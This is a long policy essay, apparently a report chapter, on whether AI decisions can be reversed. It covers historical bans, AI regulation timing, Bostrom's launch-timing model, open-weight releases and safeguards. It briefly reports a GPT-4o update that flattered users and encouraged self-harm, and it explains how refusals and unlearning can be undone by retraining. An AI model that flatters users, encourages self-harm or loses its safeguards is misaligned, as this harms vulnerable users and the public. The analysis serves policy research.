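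Leaded petrol shows how long a society can take to stop using a harmful product and how quickly it can recover. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, begin their account in the early 1920s, when General Motors chose a lead compound to stop its engines from knocking. In 1924 workers who made the compound began to hallucinate, and several died. At a one-day conference in Washington in May 1925, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. A government committee then studied 252 people for seven months and found no good grounds for a ban. It warned that longer exposure might do harm and urged further research, which the government never carried out. For the next 40 years, the industry paid for all the studies.

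Adopting leaded petrol made it harder to stop using it. It also slowed the collection of evidence, because the industry that grew up around the product controlled the research. People also forgot the alternatives. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, the General Motors chemist behind the lead additive, drove to an engineers' meeting on petrol mixed with 30% alcohol and praised the blend. A researcher at MIT who took up alcohol fuel in 1974 had never heard of the earlier work.

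In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson provided independent evidence, arguing that the lead levels doctors regarded as normal were far above natural ones. US regulators ordered cuts in 1973, and the rule survived a court challenge in 1976. By then General Motors had changed sides. It had sold its interest in the additive business in 1962, and lead ruins the catalytic converters it planned from 1970 to fit to its cars.

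Lead exposure fell quickly once governments cut lead from petrol. Between 1976 and 1980 the amount of lead used in American petrol halved, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37%. Shanghai began its phase-out in 1997. According to *Important steps to improve translation from medical research to health policy*, the share of the city's children with high blood lead fell from 57.8% that year to 25.7% in 1998 and 5.8% in 2006. Most of the delay was in deciding to act, so the quick reversal didn't protect people exposed before then.

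*Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* cites an estimate that the living US population has lost about 824 million IQ points in total from childhood exposure to leaded petrol. Lead also remains in the soil. Light aircraft continued to use leaded fuel, and *Lead exposure from general aviation emissions in the UK* describes the damage from lead as irreversible and untreatable.

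Midgley also invented chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers put into refrigerators and spray cans. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed on limits in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and rich countries ended almost all production by 1996.

Asbestos took longer. By 1960 researchers had linked it to lung cancer and to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, but Britain did not ban the last common type until 1999. The industry interfered with the evidence here too. Needleman and Gee mention that manufacturers asked that early studies of asbestos workers use "tumour" or "malignancy" instead of "cancer".

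| Technology | Strong evidence | Removal | Delay | What stayed lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol, United States | 1965 | 1995 | 30 years, or 70 from the 1925 warnings | Health and intelligence of exposed children; clean soil |
| CFCs, rich countries | 1974 | 1996 | 22 years | Full ozone layer until about 2040, and until the 2060s over Antarctica |
| Asbestos, Britain | 1960 | 1999 | 39 years | Lives, with mesothelioma still killing over 2,000 people a year |

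The starting dates are debatable, since earlier warnings existed for lead and asbestos. The delays are still much longer than the time spans in most of the AI forecasts described earlier. They also come only from technologies that people eventually withdrew, so they can't show how often societies never withdraw one.

In each case, people replaced an ingredient but kept the product it was used in, so drivers still had cars, households had refrigerators and builders had insulation. The closest equivalent for AI would be swapping a dangerous kind of model for a safer one that does the same work, and these cases give some reason to hope that societies could do that. They provide much less evidence about whether societies could give up a technology that has no good substitute, such as the car, which was Collingridge's own example and is still in use.

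### What would show the view wrong

A strong counterexample to this view would be a society that gave up something it depended on heavily, without a ready substitute, before most of the harm had happened. The Montreal Protocol is the closest case. Governments signed it before scientists had settled what was causing the ozone hole over Antarctica, and members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so no government had to act alone. But chemical companies could develop replacements and stood to profit from selling them.

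A smaller test with AI would be more informative. A country could withdraw a widely used AI system from its tax offices or hospitals for a year, for safety reasons, while its neighbours kept theirs. If services recovered within months and the government didn't reverse the decision under pressure, it would be much harder to argue that adoption takes away the ability to stop. A week's trial would prove little, because staff who remember the old way of working could cover the gaps for that long by staying late.

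## The view that restriction and delay are also hard to undo

People who want to act early often see caution as keeping other choices open, because governments can end an unnecessary pause and the world will have lost only some time. Critics of early restriction doubt this because governments may never end the pause, and the lost time matters a great deal to people who die in the meantime. The critics agree on little else. Some oppose nearly all new AI law, while others want governments to spend enormous sums preparing to regulate.

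### Laws that outlast their reasons

Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, applies the theory of real options to legislation in *The Value of Waiting* (2025). A legislature can pass an AI law now or keep the option open until it knows what needs regulating. Arrow and Fisher made the same argument about logging redwoods, but here the step that is hard to undo is passing a law.

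The argument depends on laws being hard to remove. According to a contributor to the National Law Review, laws persist because interest groups that gain from them defend them, and legislators who voted for them defend their own reputations. Winter and Bullock, legal scholars who expect AI to need regulation eventually, argue in *Radical Optionality* (2026) that rules are harder to undo than people expect. They mention a 1992 American law on home taping that personal computers made mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it. Their more serious example is nuclear power, which they think heavy regulation kept from being cheap, with the result that hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution. That figure depends on how much nuclear power would otherwise have been built, but if it is roughly right, restriction can cause a very large and lasting loss.

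Rinehart doesn't think waiting leaves AI ungoverned. The US federal government already has more than 500 regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, and agencies can use existing powers over consumer protection, discrimination and product recalls. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) also wants agencies to apply existing laws while they gather evidence, before anyone imposes "irreversible regulatory costs".

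All of this assumes that the legislature will still be able to act later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law is equally likely to be well aimed, which is worth 20, or badly aimed, which is worth −10 because nobody can repeal it. Passing it now is worth 10 − 5 = 5 on average. Waiting a year to find out, and then passing it only if it is well aimed, is worth 10 if the legislature is sure to be able to pass it. If the legislature has only a 40% chance of being able to pass anything next year, waiting is worth 4. In this example, waiting is better only if that chance is above 50%, and any harm during the year would raise that threshold.

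The chance may well be low in the United States. Winter and Bullock count 27 bills that Congress passed into law in 2023. LawAI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*, written before the 2026 midterm elections, says that passing federal legislation is harder than ever and that an AI bill would need seven Democratic votes to overcome a Senate filibuster. Rinehart's option is worth much less if Congress can rarely use it.

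Some people who favour waiting have also proposed a long commitment. Thierer (2025), in *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium*, asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI prematurely. A version of this in a June 2025 budget bill would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Winter and Bullock objected that Congress would be unlikely to reverse such a ban or to replace the state laws with federal ones. Thierer partly answers this in R Street Institute's *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws*, noting that states could still have passed rules that don't single out AI. He was also worried about the more than 1,000 AI-related measures then pending across the country. Still, ten years is longer than most of the superintelligence forecasts described earlier,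 so anyone who values keeping options open should be uneasy about giving up the option of state AI laws for that long.

A fairly easy remedy for laws that are hard to repeal is a *sunset clause*, which, as the JOLT Digest explains, ends a law on a set date unless legislators vote to renew it. If a sunset clause reduced the harm from the badly aimed law from 10 to 4, passing it now would be worth 8, and waiting would be better only if the legislature had more than an 80% chance of acting next year. Legislators also sometimes retreat without such a clause, as Colorado's did in 2025 when they voted to postpone the broad AI law they had passed a year earlier.

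Existing law protects reasonably well against harms that resemble old ones, such as fraud or a discriminatory hiring tool, but less well against new dangers. Winter and Bullock cite Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in software. A company that released a similar model to the public without warning probably would not have broken any law. Rinehart says that for existential risks, detection matters more than prevention, but officials can't detect much if companies don't have to show them anything.

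### People who die while they wait

About 170,000 people die every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how long it would be worth delaying a technology that might save most of them. The paper surprised many readers because his earlier work on existential risk helped lay the foundation of the case for precaution. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for severe heart disease rather than to Russian roulette, because the patient may die on the operating table but will certainly die without the operation.

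The paper takes a *person-affecting* perspective, which means that it counts only the interests of people who already exist. Bostrom assumes that they have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence goes well, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Launching it immediately, compared with never launching it, then raises life expectancy whenever the risk of catastrophe, $x$, satisfies

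$$(1 - x) \times 1400 > 40, \quad \text{that is,} \quad x < 97\%$$

This result is little help in deciding when to launch, because few people think the only choices are now and never. In Bostrom's main model, safety research lowers the risk from launching each year while people go on dying of other causes. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Waiting a year lowers the risk to 18%, a gain of two percentage points. But about one person in 40 dies during that year, and four-fifths of them would have survived a launch, a loss of about two points. The gain and the loss nearly cancel, so there is little reason to wait.

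Bostrom's assumptions imply a simple rule: launch once the risk has fallen to

$$p^* = \frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + \lambda} = \frac{0.0250 - 0.0007}{0.0250 + 0.1054} \approx 18.6\%$$

Here $m_0$ is the yearly risk of death without superintelligence (1/40), $m_1$ is the yearly risk after a successful launch (1/1,400), and $\lambda$ is the rate at which safety work reduces the danger from launching. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reports results that match this. If the initial risk of extinction from launching is 5%, it is best to launch at once. If it is 20%, the best wait is 8.1 months, and if it is 50%, the best wait is 9.4 years. Launching at the best time still carries a chance of human extinction, which is as high as nearly one in five in some cases.

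The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If a successful launch only raised life expectancy from 40 years to 60, the same rule would set the acceptable risk at about 6%, and someone starting from a 20% risk would wait almost 11 years instead of eight months.

In a more elaborate version, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up sharply once developers have an artificial general intelligence to study. The best plan is then usually to build one quickly and pause briefly before full deployment, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, where such a system is five years away and the risk starts at 20%, the best pause is about nine months. If people could also choose how fast to get there, they would do best to skip the five years and then pause for 1.3 years.

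That plan needs someone able to pause at the right moment. Bostrom himself says the leading developer is currently only a few months ahead, so a company acting alone might have to restart before the nine months were up. Developing the system faster before the pause also helps only if it doesn't escape control before the pause begins.

#### If future generations count

The best wait is much longer if people who don't yet exist matter too. Suppose humanity's survival is worth 1,400 life-years for each person now alive, on top of what those people gain for themselves. With the same starting risk of 20% and the same rate of safety progress, the best wait grows from eight months to about seven years. If survival is worth ten times that, the best wait is about 28 years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 1%. These figures assume that safety work keeps reducing the risk for decades, that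 future people lose nothing from the delay, and that no other disaster happens in the meantime.

The last assumption probably favors waiting too much. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the risk of launching with the risk of other catastrophes during a delay. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole. That is far below the risks that are acceptable under Bostrom's person-affecting model, but well above zero.

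In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom leaves the perspective that includes future generations for later work. He notes that his 2003 paper showed very long delays can be worthwhile on that perspective if they lower existential risk. He also says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. A commenter on the online version objected that people alive today care about their children and the survival of humanity, not just how long they themselves live. Bostrom answered that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, only that it could be one component of a more plausible view. When the commenter predicted that people would quote the paper as a general argument for acceleration, Bostrom called this "plausible".

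In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström finds this reply inadequate. He thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this analysis now and leave the other analysis for a future that may never arrive. He also points out that Bostrom says nothing about consent, and wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launches superintelligence. Bostrom answered a similar complaint by saying that analysts can work out how a choice would affect people's interests without deciding who should make it. That is fair, but most people would have no say over superintelligence, whereas a patient who needs surgery can refuse it.

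So the paper is a weak guide to when to launch, but it does show that delay causes large, permanent losses, which the benefits of precaution have to outweigh.

### What happens when a pause ends

Restrictions can also do harm after governments lift them. A *compute overhang* is a stock of computing power that developers have not yet been able to use for training. Suppose governments stop companies from training larger models for two years, while chipmakers keep making chips and researchers keep improving their methods. If the computing power available for the largest training run would normally grow fourfold each year, developers could use sixteen times as much when the pause ends as when it began. Without a pause, they would have made two fourfold increases, with a year in between to study the first model.

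Bostrom worries that such a jump would be more dangerous than steady progress, and that the public would have had no practice living with the weaker systems the jump skipped. In his extreme case, the pause lasts until ordinary home computers can run dangerous models, and nobody can govern those models any more.

This is a good objection to pausing training alone, but it applies less clearly to pauses in general. Companies that can't train larger models have less reason to buy chips, though they would still want some to run the models they already sell. Governments could also limit data centres as well as training, or lift the limit in steps. Even with a full overhang, the models that come out after the pause would probably be no more capable than those that would have existed by then anyway. The public would lose the warning that comes from seeing the intermediate models, but would gain two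 years of safety research. That is a bad trade if most useful safety research requires access to the newest models, as Bostrom believes, but it could be a good one if much of it doesn't.

The other worry is that a pause would give the lead to someone less careful. Thierer told a House committee that heavy regulation would undercut America's effort to stay ahead of China. Winter and Bullock doubt that restricting AI in democracies would lower the long-run chance of catastrophe, since research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian states. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that this worry does not justify dropping safeguards. He accepts that AI raises real security problems but thinks they call for stronger rules. A lead protects a country only if it can keep its models from being stolen. Christiano's account of recent break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic suggests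 that neither company can promise that.

How hard a pause is to undo depends on who imposes it. If the leading company uses up part of its lead, the pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last much longer, especially if it comes out of a political movement that has made the technology disreputable. A strictly enforced worldwide ban carries the greatest risk of becoming permanent, because development could not continue anywhere else. Bostrom describes one way this could happen without anyone intending it. The officials in charge are mostly healthy people with decades to live, who would personally gain by waiting a little longer. When they retire, others like them take over and make the same choice.

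A worldwide ban that slowly became permanent would be a serious, lasting loss, but people could still end it at any time, unlike extinction or a permanent loss of control. So it matters how likely the ban is to become permanent, but Bostrom gives no estimate.

### Preparing without restricting

Winter and Bullock try to avoid both kinds of commitment. Under their strategy, radical optionality, governments avoid overregulating now while building the ability to regulate well later. The strategy assumes that AI could bring a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years, that nobody knows what that change will look like, and that governments will have to oversee such a technology at some point. It also assumes that building the capacity to do so takes years, because governments have to hire scarce experts and learn to handle secret information safely. If they wait until the danger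 is unmistakable, they will probably be too late.

The "radical" part of Winter and Bullock's proposal is that governments should spend almost any amount on preparation, even on measures with a 95% chance of being wasted, because so much is at stake. Winter and Bullock are much more careful about burdening companies. They support a rule proposed under President Biden that would have required developers of the most advanced models to report their safety tests and security measures, which they estimate meant about five companies each sending an email every few months. They also want independent audits, government testing of models, protection for whistleblowers and better security against theft. They leave out broader emergency powers because a government could use those to entrench itself.

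Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reached some of the same recommendations from a very different forecast. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to change society over decades, because people and institutions take a long time to adopt new tools. They argue that drastic restrictions designed for a superintelligence could make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, partly by concentrating it in a few hands. They favour *resilience*, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, and would rather strengthen the defences around AI and learn from its use. The economist Joshua Gans has built a formal model of the argument for learning from use.

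Resilience is a sensible approach to recurring harms, such as fraud or cyberattacks, because people learn from each one how to limit the next. It offers much less protection against a single, permanent loss of control, so the case for it depends heavily on Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast being right. They have accepted something close to this. In late 2025 they published a joint statement with Kokotajlo and others from the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts are very different from theirs. Both sides agreed that a strong form of artificial general intelligence, if it arrived soon, would not be a normal technology, and that transparency, auditing and reporting are worthwhile.

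| Who | What they support or accept now | What they would hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Rinehart | Enforcing existing law; detecting dangers | New AI laws, especially rushed state laws |
| Thierer | Rules that don't single out AI | State laws aimed at AI |
| Bostrom, in most of his scenarios | Safety tests and a short pause before full deployment | Long pauses |
| Winter and Bullock | Disclosure, audits, testing, whistleblower protection | Bans and strict licensing |
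| Narayanan and Kapoor | Transparency, auditing, reporting | Strict limits on who may have powerful models |

The last three overlap considerably with what advocates of precaution want. In *The End of the AI Binary*, Frazier (2026) argued in May that the old split between people who want rapid deployment and people who want extensive testing was collapsing. Bostrom's own models give a reason to test. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the risk at launch from about 20% to 17%. In another, it shortens the wait by two years because good results let people launch sooner. He adds that tests are useful only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

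Radical optionality has the same weakness. An agency full of experts may see the danger clearly but have no legal power to stop it, and given Winter and Bullock's own figure for how few laws Congress passes, that power might not arrive in time. They think capacity takes years to build, but if the AI Futures Project's November forecast is right, governments may have about one year. Preparation also does nothing to slow the growth of dependence on AI, so stopping could become harder even as a government gets better at deciding whether to stop.

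Winter and Bullock mention a partial answer, which is for legislators to pass the restriction now but have it take effect only under stated conditions, for instance if a model passes a certain test of dangerous abilities. The restriction would burden companies little unless that happened, and a deadlocked legislature could not block it. But the condition is hard to write. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending under $6 million on the final training run of its base model, so the bill would have been out of date within months. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update such definitions, which is faster than passing a new law but gives more power to unelected officials.

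## Whether released models and knowledge can be recalled

Building up the power to regulate later helps only if officials will still have something to regulate. They will if a model stays closed, but they may not if its weights are published.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and people outside the company found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version within days. In August it published the weights of a different model, gpt-oss-120b, which people have since downloaded more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the GPT-4o update with this release, which OpenAI could not have reversed. If someone found a similar fault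 in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but nobody would have to switch to it.

Rolling back GPT-4o didn't undo anything users had already done on its advice, but it stopped the harm from growing. With published weights, the harm can continue for as long as anyone keeps a copy. According to Bengio and colleagues, deleting a model from Hugging Face and similar sites significantly hinders casual misusers but not determined ones. Companies that have built the model into their products also keep its flaws until they replace it.

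How much it matters that a released model can't be recalled depends on what the model can do. Most released models fall out of use as people move to better ones, but this gives less protection when a model has a dangerous ability. A model that finds security holes in today's software becomes less useful to attackers as engineers fix those holes. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon might be almost as useful in ten years, unless vaccines and other defences have improved by then.

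### How long a closed model stays ahead

Even if a developer keeps its own weights secret, the same abilities can become public because competitors publish theirs. Until open-weight models match the best closed ones in an ability, the few companies that have it can still limit or withdraw it, and everyone else can prepare for the time when nobody can.

Researchers measure the gap between open-weight and closed models by taking an open-weight model, finding the first closed model that did about as well on the same tests, and counting the months between their releases. The research group Epoch AI does this with an index that combines scores from dozens of tests. Its running list of findings, *Open-weight models*, reports an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and about four months between January and May 2026. The later gap was 8 points on the index, roughly the difference between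 OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Other groups have looked specifically at hacking, where a short window is most worrying. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports two kinds of test run in 2026. One was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need an expert. The other was a series of simulated computer networks. In the one AISI describes in most detail, a model has to carry out a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

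GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did as well on the short tasks as a Claude model released four months earlier. On the simulated network, it only matched one released nearly seven months earlier. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has fewer such tests. The simulated networks are also easier targets than many real ones because nobody is defending them.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also tested GLM-5.2. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported a separate estimate by Lyptus Research, which compared models by the length of the hacking tasks they can complete.

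| Who measured | What they compared | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, average | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| CAISI | General ability of GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Lyptus Research | Length of hacking task | 5.7 months |
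| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates agree fairly well, though two of the groups tested the same model. AISI had found a gap of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025, so by its measure the gap shrank. Epoch AI's October figure is at the long end of AISI's range, and it's too early to tell whether the gap is widening again.

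The measured lag is also longer on private benchmarks, which developers can't study in advance. In mid-2026, open-weight models were roughly eight to ten months behind on these, compared with four to six months on public ones. This is probably because some public questions end up in the training data, or because developers tune their models to do well on famous tests. Ordinary work is more like an unseen test, so the lag in practice may be nearer the longer figure. But it could also be shorter than measured, because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, and a serious attacker would.

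The gap in ability between open-weight and closed models can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. Lyptus Research found that the length of hacking task AI can complete has doubled about every 5.7 months since 2024, which is also its estimate of the lag. The best open-weight models could therefore handle tasks about half as long as the best closed ones. That is a difference of an hour and a half when closed models can handle three-hour tasks, and 12 hours when they can handle 24-hour tasks.

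All these figures describe gaps that open-weight models have already closed. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. AISI warns that its results can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

The figures also measure the lag from a model's release, which may come long after the company finished building it. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and releases it in May, and a competitor publishes an equally good open-weight model in September. The measured lag is four months, but the ability had existed for eight. The first four months help the rest of the world only if the company uses them to warn people or fix things.

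This complication is becoming more important. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the Trump administration has rejected or pulled back several models. If companies hold their best models back, open-weight models may seem to catch up with the frontier while the real frontier moves further away. Holding models back might also slow followers, since one way to train a model is to have it imitate a stronger one's answers.

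### Whether safeguards can survive release

If nobody can take a model back, its protection has to be in the weights themselves, and most current protection isn't. Companies put filters around closed models to screen requests and answers, and they ban abusive users. Anyone who runs a model on their own computer can leave the filters out. Companies also train models to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can train the refusals away. Some researchers have tried "unlearning", or removing dangerous knowledge from a finished model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, concluded that a small amount of further training can bring the knowledge back.

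In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from ever learning the dangerous material. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one). For some of the models, they first removed documents about biology that might help someone make a weapon. A program flagged documents by searching for terms from a list of suspicious keywords. The strict version of the filter removed every flagged document, which was more than 8% of the total. In a milder version, a small AI model checked the flagged documents in the last part of the training text and kept those it judged harmless. The filtering needed less than 1% as much computing as the training.

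The researchers then simulated an attack by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over 10,000 steps. The models still did badly on multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. They withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models with other safeguards, and their general abilities matched those of the unfiltered models.

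This is strong evidence that a safeguard can outlast release, but the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone included it in the request or gave them a search tool. Adding a second kind of safeguard helped with this, but no combination the researchers tried could withstand an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information. The retraining also used only about one token for every 1,800 in the original training. So the experiment shows that the safeguard is hard to undo, but an attacker with more resources might still manage it. Casper and colleagues accept that enough retraining can undo the safeguards of any model, and that developers can only hope to make it burdensome.

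It isn't clear how well filtering training data would work for frontier models, which are far larger. Casper and colleagues note that models can sometimes infer things their training data never stated, and that researchers who tried a form of filtering on gpt-oss found it ineffective. Filtering may work least well against hacking, because attacking software takes largely the same knowledge as defending it.

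Data filtering is one of the most promising safeguards for a published model, but developers also have to do it before training, when they don't yet know how capable the model will be and can't judge whether publishing it would be safe. If the filter misses something, they may learn this only at the end of a long training run and have to start again.

Before release, developers can also test a model as an attacker would. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss by retraining it for harmful purposes, and reported that the result stayed below its threshold for high capability. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) notes that gpt-oss-120b nevertheless scored only 1.2 percentage points below a frontier closed model on questions about practical problems in biology. Such tests are useful but cover only the methods known on the day of release. The weights will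 still be available when somebody invents a better way to retrain them or connects the model to better tools.

Developers can keep the ability to withdraw a model a little longer through a *staged release*. They first offer the model through their own servers, to gradually larger groups, and publish the weights only if nothing alarming happens. Until then, they can withdraw it as quickly as OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update. The wait lets developers act on what they learn, but they learn mostly about accidental faults and ordinary misuse, because people who use the model through the developer's servers can't do everything to it that they could with the weights.

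### Knowledge without the weights

A company can lose control of its weights without publishing them. Bengio and colleagues found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights up to December 2025, although they thought data centres might not withstand the most sophisticated attackers. Christiano's more recent account of break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic makes that record less reassuring. A theft would be as permanent as a release, and the thief would have no reputation to protect and no reason to keep the safeguards. But a thief who wanted an advantage would have good reason not to share the copy, so fewer people would have it. Some security improvements would be quick, but Bengio and colleagues expect others, such as securing the hardware supply, to take years.

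Findings are harder to protect than weights, because people can remember them and others can discover them independently. For example, in December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, and they don't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. The companies restricted access to the findings, and they are not publishing their methods or saying exactly when they made the discoveries.

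By contrast, Anthropic had published less sensitive results in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains improved attacks on a new digital signature scheme and on a deliberately weakened version of a common cipher. Neither attack threatened a system in use, so publishing them helped cryptographers at little risk.

The government wanted to go further than restricting the later findings. VandeHei reported that the Trump administration had asked the companies to pause this research and that some intelligence officials feared China could steal it. It isn't clear whether all the companies paused. Citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, Anthropic and OpenAI argue that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

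They have a point, since the two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months. The flaws are in the mathematics, so a third group with a good enough model could presumably find them too. The announcement makes this a little more likely, because it tells rivals that there is something to look for. But keeping the secret for only a year or two can still be very useful, because it gives people time to switch to cryptography that doesn't share the flaws, which would make the knowledge nearly useless. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish switching their own systems several years from now and have brought this forward to the first half of 2027. Even a complete switch would leave some lasting loss, because anyone who has stored old encrypted messages could still try to read them.

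Some knowledge does disappear. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that designing a nuclear weapon takes tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people learn by working with others and can't fully write down. They drew on weapons designers' recollections and the history of bomb programmes. Britain took more than five years to test a bomb after deciding to build one in 1947, even though some of its scientists had worked on the American bomb during the war. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American project and still took four years after Hiroshima to test one. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that nuclear weapons could be uninvented in a limited sense, because if designers retired without training successors, later generations would partly have to reinvent them.

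Trained models don't fade like this. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without knowing how it was trained. The file doesn't change with disuse, and copying it costs almost nothing. A good model can also explain how such models work and write much of the code for training another, so it preserves some of the know-how that produced it.

Building a new frontier model may depend more on unwritten skill, as weapons design does. The mixed results with filtering suggest that small details of the method matter, and developers often don't publish them. Still, open-weight developers usually catch up with closed ones within months, so unwritten skill can't be much of an obstacle for well-funded teams. Their speed is weak evidence about how fast the skill would decay if everybody stopped, because these teams are practising every day.

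Even after a long halt, the papers, code and old models would survive, so people could probably restart AI development much faster than Britain built its atomic bomb. Supporters of a pause therefore can't expect dangerous know-how to fade while it lasts, and critics have less reason to fear that a long pause would destroy the technology for good.

AI might also weaken the protection that tacit knowledge gives in other fields. On the biology questions that Zhang describes, the best models scored within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. But a written test covers only what people can put into words, and much laboratory skill is manual and hard to describe.

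### The case for publishing anyway

People also like open weights partly because they are permanent. Nobody can change or withdraw a model that users hold themselves, so a researcher can repeat an experiment on exactly the same model years later. Z.ai made this a selling point. According to a Lawfare article, it promised access without borders when it released GLM-5.2, the day after a US export order led Anthropic to switch off its two most capable models for every customer.

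Open weights also let outsiders check and adapt models. Casper and colleagues mention that after DeepSeek published R1, independent researchers could do safety work on a model close to the frontier. Gomes (2026) writes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that only 30 countries have public cloud centres with the specialised chips AI needs. For many other countries, adapting a downloaded model is the main alternative to depending on a foreign provider.

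These are good reasons to have capable open-weight models, but they don't require every model to be open. Bengio and colleagues think the benefits may outweigh the added risk for models that aren't capable enough to be dangerous. The hard cases are models that would be very useful but would also give real help to someone planning mass harm.

The most disputed argument is about defence. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for a mix of open and proprietary models so that defensive tools can spread widely. Hugging Face has used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, believes systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of SaferAI, calls this overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A hospital can't adapt as quickly as a ransomware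 gang, which can change its tactics in a week.

Recent evidence supports Papadatos's point about speed. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. In the long run defenders may gain more than attackers, since a company can search its own software for flaws before selling it. Keeping the strongest models closed for some months gives defenders a head start, if they can use those models.

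A developer might also consider the *marginal risk* of its release, meaning the harm it would add to what existing models already make possible. If a competitor will publish an equally capable model in three months, releasing one now brings the danger forward by three months but adds little permanent risk. However, as Bengio and colleagues point out, small increases accumulate. If each release raises the risk by 2% over the one before, 35 releases double it, even though no single developer's contribution looked serious.

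### What controls can still reach

Gomes argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative push people towards smuggled chips, foreign providers and private copies that nobody monitors. US authorities broke up one network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted chips between October 2024 and May 2025. This shows that some people evade restrictions, but to judge whether the restrictions reduced the risk, one would need to know how many others gave up.

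Hosting companies can restore some of the control that a developer gives up by publishing a model's weights. The largest open-weight models need servers that few people own, so most users rent access from these companies. Truth on the Market argues that firms providing access are often the best placed to deal with misuse. They can check who their customers are, keep records, and stop serving a model within hours, but they can't stop people who run it on their own servers.

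Controls on hosting also work only for a limited time. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier models within a year. These are newer models rather than the original ones, but the ability is what matters to a misuser. If large open-weight models follow closed ones by four to seven months and small ones arrive within twelve, controls on hosting add at most five to eight months of delay.

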